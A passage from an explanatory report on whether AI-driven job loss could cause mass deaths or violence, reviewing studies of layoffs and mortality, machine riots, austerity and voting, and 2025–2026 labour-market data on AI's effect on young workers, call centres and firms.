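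Mass layoffs are harder to interpret than closures because a firm may choose to dismiss its least healthy workers. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore also compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. They again found an increase in deaths, which the firms' choice of whom to dismiss can't explain.

Two Nordic studies examined job loss caused by workplace closures. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, studied 33,070 Danish men who had held steady full-time jobs. They weighted a much larger comparison group to match these men in health, work history and other respects. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose after job loss, as did suicide attempts and hospital treatment for alcohol problems and mental illness. Cancer deaths did not rise, which makes the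 result more believable, because cancer usually develops too slowly for a recent layoff to cause it. Eliason and Storrie (2009), in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?*, covered every workplace closure in Sweden in 1987 and 1988.

Evidence from poorer countries is scarcer. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) linked employment, hospital and death records for 2002 to 2018 from Brazil, which has one of the world's highest murder rates. About half of the extra deaths among men after job loss came from accidents, assaults and other external causes.

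| Men who lost their jobs | Extra deaths at first | Extra deaths later |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Sullivan and von Wachter | 50 to 100% in the year after | 10 to 15% after twenty years |
| Denmark, Browning and Heinesen | 84% in the year of job loss, 36% over years 1 to 4 | 10% over years 1 to 20 |
| Sweden, Eliason and Storrie | 44% over the first four years | none |
| Brazil, Amorim and colleagues | 23% over up to eight years | not measured |

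Unlike men's, women's overall death rate did not rise after job loss in Sweden or Brazil. In the short run, though, suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among both men and women in Sweden. The Pennsylvania records included too few women with long, steady employment to study.

Some studies find no harm even among men. Sullivan and von Wachter cite Finnish research that found no rise in deaths. *Does job loss cause ill health?* (2009) found no effect on several measures of physical and mental health among Americans approaching retirement whose employers had gone out of business. That fits the Pennsylvania result for older men. But *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) found that sudden firm closures in the Netherlands raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. On balance, it is fairly well established that losing a steady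 job can kill men in mid-career, though the size of the risk varies widely between countries.

### Car plants, Chinese imports and robots

Layoffs can also harm people who never worked at the firm. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, compared 29 American manufacturing counties near car plants that closed with 83 near plants that stayed open. Five years after a closure, the annual opioid death rate among working-age adults had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 relative to the other counties. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at about 20 per 100,000. They report the overall rise as 85 per cent, but 8.6 is 72 per cent of the 12 deaths per 100,000 they give for comparison.

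Only ten local labour markets had a closure, so the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 14.6. It also comes from the US during an opioid epidemic, and a closure can't cause many overdoses where opioids are hard to get. If all of America's roughly 200 million working-age adults lived in counties like these, the estimate would imply about 17,000 more opioid deaths a year.

*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2020) uses a change in American trade law. Before 2000, Congress could have ended China's low tariffs in any year, and the rates would have jumped to levels set in 1930. The gap between the two rates measured how much this threat protected an industry, so one whose tariff could have risen from 4 to 34 per cent had 30 percentage points of protection. Congress removed the threat in October 2000. Counties where many people worked in industries with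 a large gap suddenly faced much more competition because of tariffs set seventy years earlier.

In their 2018 draft, Pierce and Schott found that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people than one at the 25th. The average in 2000 was 5. The increase was mainly among white people of working age.

Pierce and Schott's findings on other causes of death are less settled. In the abstract of a 2016 draft, they reported more suicides in the exposed counties, but in the 2018 draft they found little connection. In the 2016 draft, they also reported fewer fatal heart attacks there, the opposite of what happened to the Danish men, so a bad local economy evidently changes the causes of death as well as the number of deaths.

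*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) is the study closest to the worry about AI. It found that factory automation between 1993 and 2007 raised deaths from all causes among American men and women aged 45 to 54, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Overdoses, suicides, murders and heart disease all contributed. Yale University put the effect of each additional robot per 1,000 workers at about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men of that age, and nearly four per 100,000 women. The country added roughly one robot per 1,000 workers over the period. Eight deaths is a small increase, about 1.5 per cent of the usual rate for men in that age group, but it affected people throughout the areas that automated, whether or not they lost a job to a robot.

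### Why deaths can fall in a recession

In rich countries, deaths have often fallen when unemployment rose, the opposite of what we would expect if losing a job is so dangerous. Christopher Ruhm's *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) compared American states from 1972 to 1991 and found that total deaths fell by about half a per cent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, although suicides rose. Ruhm found that this pattern had largely disappeared in later data.

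The Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 hit some parts of the United States much harder than others. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues used these differences in *Lives Versus Livelihoods* to estimate that a rise in unemployment as large as the one in that recession lowers the annual death rate by 2.3 per cent for at least ten years. The United States had about 2.4 million deaths a year at the time, so this is roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year. They estimate that older people, most of whom were not working, account for about three quarters of the fall. They attribute most of the fall to side effects of reduced economic activity, particularly cleaner air.

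Both findings can be true because they are about different people. Imagine a recession in which 5 million men lose steady jobs. Normally about 20,000 of them would die in a year, and a 75 per cent increase adds 15,000 deaths. If less traffic and cleaner air cut deaths in the rest of the population by 3 per cent, that prevents about 71,000 deaths. The national total falls by 56,000, even though many more of the men who lost jobs die. Sullivan and von Wachter similarly explain that most people in a recession keep their jobs and may gain some free time, while the men in their study lost a large part of their lifetime income and mostly went back to work at lower pay.

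The evidence from recessions is less reassuring about AI than it seems. Air gets cleaner in a recession because factories and lorries run less. If AI replaced workers while the economy grew, people would lose their jobs without getting cleaner air. They would get that benefit only if layoffs led to a slump in spending of the kind Citrini described.

This benefit may also not extend to poor countries. Amorim and colleagues show that deaths in Brazil have tended to rise when employment fell.

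### If ten million people lost their jobs

Suppose AI displaces 10 million workers whose death rate would otherwise be 4 per 1,000 a year, roughly the rate in the Pennsylvania study in the late 1980s and early 1990s. That is about 40,000 deaths a year. The table adds the increases that Sullivan and von Wachter measured. The last row allows for ageing, since the death rate among the men in Pennsylvania had passed 10 per 1,000 by the early 2000s.

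| | Deaths without job loss | Extra deaths, low estimate | Extra deaths, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| A later year at the same death rate | 40,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| A year two decades on | 100,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

As a rough check, the Dutch figure of 0.6 percentage points of extra risk would mean 60,000 deaths among 10 million people over five years, which is similar to the earlier estimate.

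These deaths are early, so the loss can also be measured in years of life. If each of the 10 million people lost 1 to 1.5 years, the total would be 10 to 15 million years, equivalent to about 125,000 to 190,000 lives of 80 years.

The table's figures are probably too high for a typical group of workers, because they are based on men who lost long-held jobs. If half of the 10 million were women, and their overall death rate did not rise, the figures would halve. But the table leaves out harm to other people, such as neighbours who die of overdoses. It also leaves out harm to children; Amorim and colleagues found that the children of displaced men in Brazil went to hospital more often.

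Even so, the high estimate for the first year is about the number of people who die on American roads each year. That would be a public health disaster, but far short of millions of deaths. Even at the high estimate, 250 million people would have to lose their jobs at once to cause a million extra deaths in the first year. If all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers lost their jobs, the same rate would give about 14 million extra deaths. Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe is a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

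The worldwide figure is not a forecast, because a world in which every worker had lost their job would have other problems too. The stress of losing a job can't by itself kill millions or billions of people. Anyone who claims that many deaths has to describe what else would happen. People would have to go without food, clean water or medicine on a huge scale, as in a famine, or a war or epidemic would have to follow.

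### Does money protect people?

Part of the harm seems to come from lost income. In Pennsylvania, the men's earnings were 15 to 20 per cent lower in the long run, and the risk of death tended to rise more for those who lost more pay. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower average pay could account for 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run increase in deaths. They warn that the link may not be causal, because a condition such as depression could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life.

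The Brazilian results suggest that lost income alone does not explain why layoffs raise the risk of death. Women's labour income fell by up to 39 per cent after a layoff and men's by up to 36 per cent, but only men became more likely to die.

Amorim and colleagues also tested the effect of unemployment benefit. A Brazilian worker's eligibility depends partly on the exact date of dismissal, so workers on either side of the cut-off are nearly identical except that only one group gets the money. The benefit lasts three to five months and replaces 81 per cent of pay on average. For men over 35, it largely cancelled the rise in hospital admissions from accidents and violence during the first year. It may also have reduced deaths from those causes, but the evidence for this is weak. It had no clear effect on heart disease and other illnesses.

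The pattern is similar for crime. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (2022), found that men became about 23 per cent more likely to be prosecuted after a layoff. Unemployment benefit cancelled the increase, but only until the payments stopped.

Denmark has public health care and high unemployment benefits, but its 84 per cent increase in deaths in the first year after job loss is in the upper half of the Pennsylvania range. This suggests that a generous welfare state does not prevent most of the deaths in that first year. Sweden's increase was smaller and ended after four years, so its safety net may have helped men recover. These comparisons are rough because the studies chose their workers differently and covered different years.

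Comparisons within the United States are also mixed. The research brief *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* (Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien) reports that generous safety nets appear to reduce the harm from automation. *U.S. state policy contexts and mortality of working-age adults* finds lower death rates in states with more liberal labour and tax policies, but these states differ in many other ways. Noelke and Beckfield (2014) expected generous unemployment benefits to weaken the effect of job loss on older workers' deaths, but found no evidence of this in *Recessions, Job Loss, and Mortality among Older Workers*.

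Cash saves many more lives where people are very poor. Aaron Richterman and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2023, compared 37 low- and middle-income countries before and after governments introduced large cash programmes. The programmes were associated with a fall of about 20 per cent in women's risk of death and 8 per cent in young children's. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Kenya in which poor households in randomly chosen villages received a single payment of $1,000. Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the payments cut deaths in the first year of life by 48 per cent. The effect was largest for families who received the money around the time of a birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor.

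Extra money does much less for health in a rich country with public health care. David Cesarini and colleagues (2016) studied Swedish lottery players and found that winning had no significant effect on how long adults lived. Most of the winners already had enough to eat and could see a doctor, so we can learn little from the result about what happens to someone who loses all their income.

Income therefore protects people best against the kinds of death that would make up a catastrophe. A rich government that replaced lost wages could probably prevent hunger and some of the violence, but not all of the heart attacks and suicides. A government too poor to replace lost wages would face a much larger problem.

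### Threshing machines and riots

In the winter of 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The machines had replaced threshing by hand, which had been their main winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements and other records to find which parishes had the machines, and compared those parishes with a list of nearly 3,000 incidents of unrest.

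Parishes with machines were roughly twice as likely to have a riot. Farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat. The machines were mainly useful for wheat, so parishes with suitable soil had more of them for reasons unrelated to how troublesome the labourers were. These parishes also had more riots. The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby, and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land that used to support the labourers.

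This is the best historical evidence that replacing workers can cause unrest. The rioters destroyed a great deal of property but killed almost nobody. The state killed more people than they did. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

### Robots, spending cuts and votes

In modern democracies, people who lose out to machines have mostly responded by voting. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which job each voter would probably have had before the robots came, and how easily a machine could do it. A voter's present job could be misleading, because robots may already have pushed the voter out of a better one. People more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and tradition.

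Voting for a radical party is legal, and most such parties have not ended democracy where they gained power, but the Nazis did. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Gregori Galofré-Vilà, Christopher Meissner, Martin McKee and David Stuckler examined four German elections between 1930 and 1933, when the government was cutting spending and raising taxes in the middle of the Depression. The Nazi vote share was 2 to 5 percentage points higher in districts where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, which is roughly the gap between an average district and a fairly hard-hit one.

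The Nazis' share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, so differences in austerity explain only part of their rise. Germany had also lost a war and had a weak constitution and private armies in the streets. Other research suggests that unemployed Germans were more likely to turn to the Communists than to the Nazis. But Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also found that the districts with the deepest cuts had higher death rates and were more likely to vote for the Nazis. Both the loss of income and the government's response to it seem to have mattered politically.

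The German case also shows how economic distress could contribute to far more deaths than any riot. The Nazi party, which gained from the distress, took control of a modern state and used it to murder millions of people and start a world war. Unemployment was also extremely high in the United States in 1932, but American voters chose Franklin Roosevelt. Anyone forecasting that AI would lead to something like Nazism would have to explain why a country would follow Germany's path rather than that of the United States.

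### Drought and civil war

Lost income may also cause mass death by leading to war. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. War damages economies, so a simple comparison of growth and conflict can't show which caused the other. To isolate the effect of growth, they used changes in rainfall, which affect income in farming countries but aren't caused by war. A drop of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half.

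They counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so their count includes many small wars. Antonio Ciccone disputed the result in 2011, arguing that it depends on measuring year-to-year changes in rainfall. He found no solid link between conflict and unusually dry years.

Even if the original finding is right, it comes from countries where most people farmed and many governments were weak. Losing a job is unlikely to lead an office worker in a rich country to join a rebel army. The finding is more relevant to poor countries that AI could hurt indirectly, through lost exports or aid.

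### The argument that AI creates the conditions for violence

In 2026 the press reported a stronger claim from the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage. Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, asked whether the public would "explode into violence" and quoted him as saying that "AI generates the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence." The National (2026) also reported his view that the prospect of mass unemployment and the way technology executives talk were leading some people to feel that violence was their only recourse.

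The quotation comes from *Beyond Misuse*, an article that Veilleux-Lepage published in April 2026 through the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI causes real or perceived harm, such as lost jobs, surveillance, or higher electricity prices near a data centre.
2. Nobody seems responsible. A worker loses a job to a system, and no manager decided to single that worker out. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap.
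3. Laws, benefits and retraining change more slowly than AI, so people come to believe that no legal route will help them.
4. A few of them turn to violence. Since they can't identify who harmed them, they attack whoever or whatever represents AI, such as an executive, a local councillor or a power substation.

Unemployment is only one part of this argument, although it comes first in Wilkins's headline. Veilleux-Lepage also claims much less than the quotation suggests. He describes the article as a theoretical framework that tests no hypothesis and does not predict the amount or timing of violence. He calls the conditions necessary but not sufficient, and notes that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, but fewer than a handful have allegedly carried out attacks. He also warns that treating critics of AI as extremists could make violence more likely.

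The two attacks he begins with support his point that anger about AI can turn violent, but neither is evidence about unemployment. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and investigators found writings in which he warned that AI would probably cause human extinction. Days earlier, somebody had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

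Veilleux-Lepage cites the World Economic Forum's projection that 92 million jobs will disappear by 2030, but doesn't mention that the Forum expected 170 million new ones over the same period. The projection also covers several economic trends, not only AI.

The studies of riots and votes support the first and third steps fairly well. Machines caused riots in 1830, and having other work nearby made riots less likely. The accountability gap is harder to assess. Farm labourers knew which farmer owned the threshing machine, and they attacked the machine. If people can't tell who has harmed them, they might attack a substitute, as Veilleux-Lepage expects, blame immigrants or a foreign country, or give up. Nobody has yet tested which response is most common.

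The fourth step describes scattered attacks, which fall far short of mass harm. The deadliest outcomes in the historical evidence came through civil war or a murderous government. Veilleux-Lepage says his framework draws mainly on North America, Britain and western Europe, while the evidence that falling income leads to civil war comes from Africa. His article is a reasonable basis for protecting councillors and researchers, but it doesn't support a forecast of mass violence.

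### When there is no other work

Nearly all of these shocks were local and happened in economies where other work existed. Most of the men in Pennsylvania found new jobs, though usually at lower pay, and English labourers could eventually move to the towns. If AI did all work more cheaply than people, workers would not have these options, and the effects could be much larger than those measured here.

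Job loss may be more deadly when many other people are out of work. In Denmark, it killed more men where local unemployment was high. Noelke and Beckfield found that it was especially deadly for older Americans during a downturn. In the Pennsylvania data, men whose average earnings were 10 per cent lower had a death rate about 5 per cent higher. If that relationship held for much larger losses, halving everybody's pay would raise deaths by about 40 per cent. Among 170 million American workers with a death rate of 4 per 1,000, that would be roughly 270,000 extra deaths a year, which would count as mass harm even without famine or war. But the calculation treats a correlation as a cause, assumes that nobody receives help, and goes far beyond the pay cuts the men suffered. The Swedish lottery results suggest that the true effect of money would be smaller.

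During the Great Depression, by contrast, suicides rose but deaths as a whole fell and life expectancy increased, according to *Life and Death During the Great Depression* (2009) by José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux. Around a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and at first there was little public support. Very high unemployment across a whole country therefore does not inevitably cause a large rise in deaths, even when the safety net is weak. But output also collapsed in those years, and most people were back at work within a decade. No country has yet permanently lost most of its jobs while its economy kept growing, so nobody has measured what that would do to people's health or politics.

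## What labour markets show so far

By late 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Yet US unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026. If employers were already replacing people with AI on a large scale, unemployment should have been rising towards the 10 per cent in Citrini's scenario.

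The low unemployment rate is good evidence that no large wave of job losses has begun. But the rate also falls when people stop looking for work, and that accounts for much of its fall in 2026. National figures can't isolate the effect of AI, so economists compare workers in jobs that AI could do with workers in other jobs.

### The November jobs report

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by 178,000 that month and by about a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent over the year, while prices rose about 3.7 per cent.

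Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring.

The loss of 6,000 jobs in November means little by itself, because a monthly change must be about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, according to the official report for October, *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). A chart in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) shows that monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. The three-month average is a better guide, and *A weakening labor market* (Gould) put it at a gain of only 47,000 jobs a month.

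For the unemployment rate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. A laid-off programmer who drives a taxi on Friday nights is therefore employed, and one who has given up looking for work is outside the labour force. In October 2026, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job. Another 4.8 million were working part time because they could not get full-time hours, 339,000 more than in September.

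The table compares late 2026 with November 2025. It draws on the official reports, Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026), and Hunt Scanlon's *Unemployment Rises to Four-Year High*.

| | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% (November) |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million (November) |
| Labour force as a share of people aged 16 and over (participation) | 62.5% | 61.9% (October) |
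| People with jobs as a share of people aged 16 and over | 59.6% | 59.3% (November) |
| People out of work for 27 weeks or more | 1.9 million | 2.0 million (October) |

The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 and the labour force by about a million, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. The share of people with jobs went down. If the million people who left the labour force had kept looking for work without finding any, unemployment would have been about 4.6 per cent.

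Some of that million may never have left, because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January and does not usually recalculate earlier months. A comparison across January can therefore mix real changes with corrections. Participation showed little net change between January and October 2026, which suggests that some of the drop came from the new estimates.

Ageing and lower immigration explain much of the rest. Retirements shrink the labour force regardless of AI, and fewer immigrants means fewer new workers. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank told Carbonaro that for these reasons the country needs fewer new jobs to stay at full employment. The Washington Examiner's *Economy added 64,000 jobs in November* had suggested a year earlier that the number needed might be close to zero, or even negative if more people were leaving the country than arriving, which would make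 47,000 a month enough.

Few people between 25 and 54 retire, so their employment is a better test of whether AI is driving large numbers of people out of the labour force. If it were, employment in this age group should have fallen too. In July 2026 it was near its highest level in decades, according to an analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, described in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

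Real hourly pay was about 0.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, even though employers usually have to raise pay when workers are scarce. Most of the fall came from inflation, which affects everyone. AI could also hold down pay without raising unemployment, if displaced workers accept worse jobs, but economists who compare AI-exposed workers with others have found little effect on pay so far.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

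The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses records from ADP, which handles the pay of about one in six American workers, to compare people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no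 comparable gap.

The gap seems to have opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising. Base pay had hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A new accountant, for example, knows the rules but has never dealt with a client who is hiding something. This difference would explain why AI competes more with beginners than with their managers.

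A gap of this size could exist without much effect on national unemployment. Suppose 5 million people aged 22 to 25 would now have exposed jobs if those jobs had kept pace. A 19 per cent shortfall would be 950,000 jobs. Even if all 950,000 people were out of work and looking, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.6 percentage points higher. Many of them have probably found other jobs or stayed in education.

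### Interest rates and earlier recessions

The decline seems to have started too early for AI to explain all of it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates quickly in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates make firms cautious about hiring. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review by economists at Stanford, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. The review also points to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for such influences in an earlier update, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI was much better by then, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

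In the August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates can't fully explain the gap, since it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that the groups were already diverging somewhat before AI tools became common, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They describe what happened and don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

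Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in public data. They measured how far employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries among workers aged 22 to 24, then subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16 per cent by the end of 2025. In a separate national survey that runs to September 2026, the fall was about 12 per cent, but that estimate is fragile because it drops to about 2 per cent when the data are averaged differently.

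Meng and Chen then applied the same measure to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, long before generative AI, and found relative losses of about 15 and 18 per cent. Young people in office jobs evidently suffer most whenever firms cut back, so the recent pattern is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

The recent fall, however, was larger than Meng and Chen usually found outside downturns, and the United States had no recession between 2023 and 2025. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, whereas recently their employment seems to have held steady or grown slightly. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, particularly since 2024, but nobody has shown how much.

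### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Exposure is only a guess about where AI might matter. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers to find out who used it. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. They linked the answers to government records of every worker's pay and hours, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

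Two years after ChatGPT's release, a Danish study ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent in either direction. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day. Employment had fallen among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

Although these totals held steady, the work itself was changing. About 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, roughly 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written, which is a small example of reinstatement. Some users moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but they were too few to raise the average.

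The Danish result is the best evidence that early chatbots did not cut jobs at the firms that used them. But the records end in December 2024, before agents could do a day's work. And if employers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, comparing firms with and without chatbots would not show the drop in hiring.

By contrast, a study of American firms by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, cited by Meng and Chen, found that firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring. They inferred adoption from job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements show who uses a general tool such as a chatbot. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also be reorganising far more than firms that buy their staff a subscription, so both results could be right about the firms they cover.

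### Studies of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. If the country had 100 workers and one programmer became a nurse, the mix would change by one per cent. Large-scale automation should make the mix change unusually fast as workers leave exposed occupations. Brookings, whose researchers worked on the Budget Lab's first report, describes the mix as broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying this began before most workplaces had AI.

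The Yale team also checked whether a growing share of the unemployed came from exposed occupations, as would be expected if AI were displacing workers. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the team found no such trend. By June 2026 the tracker still showed changes similar to those that followed the arrival of computers and the internet, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

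McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 with a different measure. He identified jobs in which people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate many of the tasks, and compared unemployment among workers in those jobs and all other workers. Workers in those jobs had not fared worse. He attributed this partly to AI's uneven abilities. He found no occupation in the government's list in which people used Claude for every task, and complex work still needed someone to direct the AI and catch its errors. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

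SIEPR reported that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

These results conflict less with the figures on young workers than the headlines suggest. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a large loss among them barely changes an average for all ages. A study of unemployment by occupation also leaves out the people firms have stopped hiring, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and a graduate who has never had one has no occupation on record. These graduates' difficulty shows in the unemployment rate for recent graduates, which reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before.

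### When firms blame AI for layoffs

Companies increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs, but some may be reversing overhiring, as Klein suggested, and others want to free up money to invest in AI. In a Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites, only 5 per cent of firms reported that AI had affected their number of employees, and as many reported an increase as a decrease.

Layoff announcements can also understate the effect of AI, because a firm that leaves 500 junior posts empty does not have to tell anyone. Personnel managers told researchers that AI was affecting their firms mainly through merged roles and decisions not to hire. Their account fits the payroll data better than the layoff announcements do.

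### Freelancers and call centres

Clients can stop using freelancers at short notice, so the effects of AI may appear early in freelance work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online platform, where the number of writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent in the four months after ChatGPT's release. The report also cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

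Call centres are a larger test, because chatbots can answer many of the questions their staff handle. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The workforce was smaller than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, which had not happened before in quarterly data since 2009. The most recent year-on-year fall was the steepest.

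The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, these jobs used to grow in step with other office work. After ChatGPT's release, they stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though firms could also have been cutting costs in other ways.

Revelio Labs also followed call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Only 10.8 per cent of them moved into technical support, software or similar roles, where typical pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. The figures don't cover people who left and didn't find another job.

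In the Philippines, by contrast, the contact-centre association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, 4 per cent more than before, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also describes a growing industry, but says the challenge is creating entry-level opportunities. Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) adds that revenue is still rising while job growth slows, which is what we would expect if each worker were handling more business with the help of AI.

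The industry association's count deserves some caution, because the association has a reason to reassure its clients and the government. But the Philippine and global figures can both be accurate if companies in rich countries are closing call centres at home and sending the remaining work to Manila. AI may help them do this. In an experiment that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant made call-centre staff 15 per cent more productive on average, and the least experienced about 30 per cent more productive. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that easier translation also makes it easier for countries to trade labour.

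If every call centre became 15 per cent more productive and customers made the same number of calls, the industry would need 13 per cent fewer people. The actual fall is less than half that, so either many centres have not yet adopted AI or they are handling more calls. Filipino workers could keep gaining from work that moves abroad, but only until companies can automate those calls too.

Jamaica shows how hard it is to identify the cause of job losses in a single country. Outsourcing employment there fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), industry leaders blame low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, so it can't explain earlier losses. Clients may also have moved work from Jamaica to the Philippines for reasons unrelated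 to AI.

### Is the effect late, or is it not coming?

Some economists think the fall in junior hiring is the beginning of a larger effect of AI on employment that hasn't had time to appear. Firms bought computers throughout the 1980s, but the measurable gains came only in the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganised their work. The Census Bureau's survey in 2026 found that only about 20 per cent of American firms used AI, and most of those used it for only a few purposes. A firm with a system that can do a day's programming may still need months to decide which projects to trust it with.

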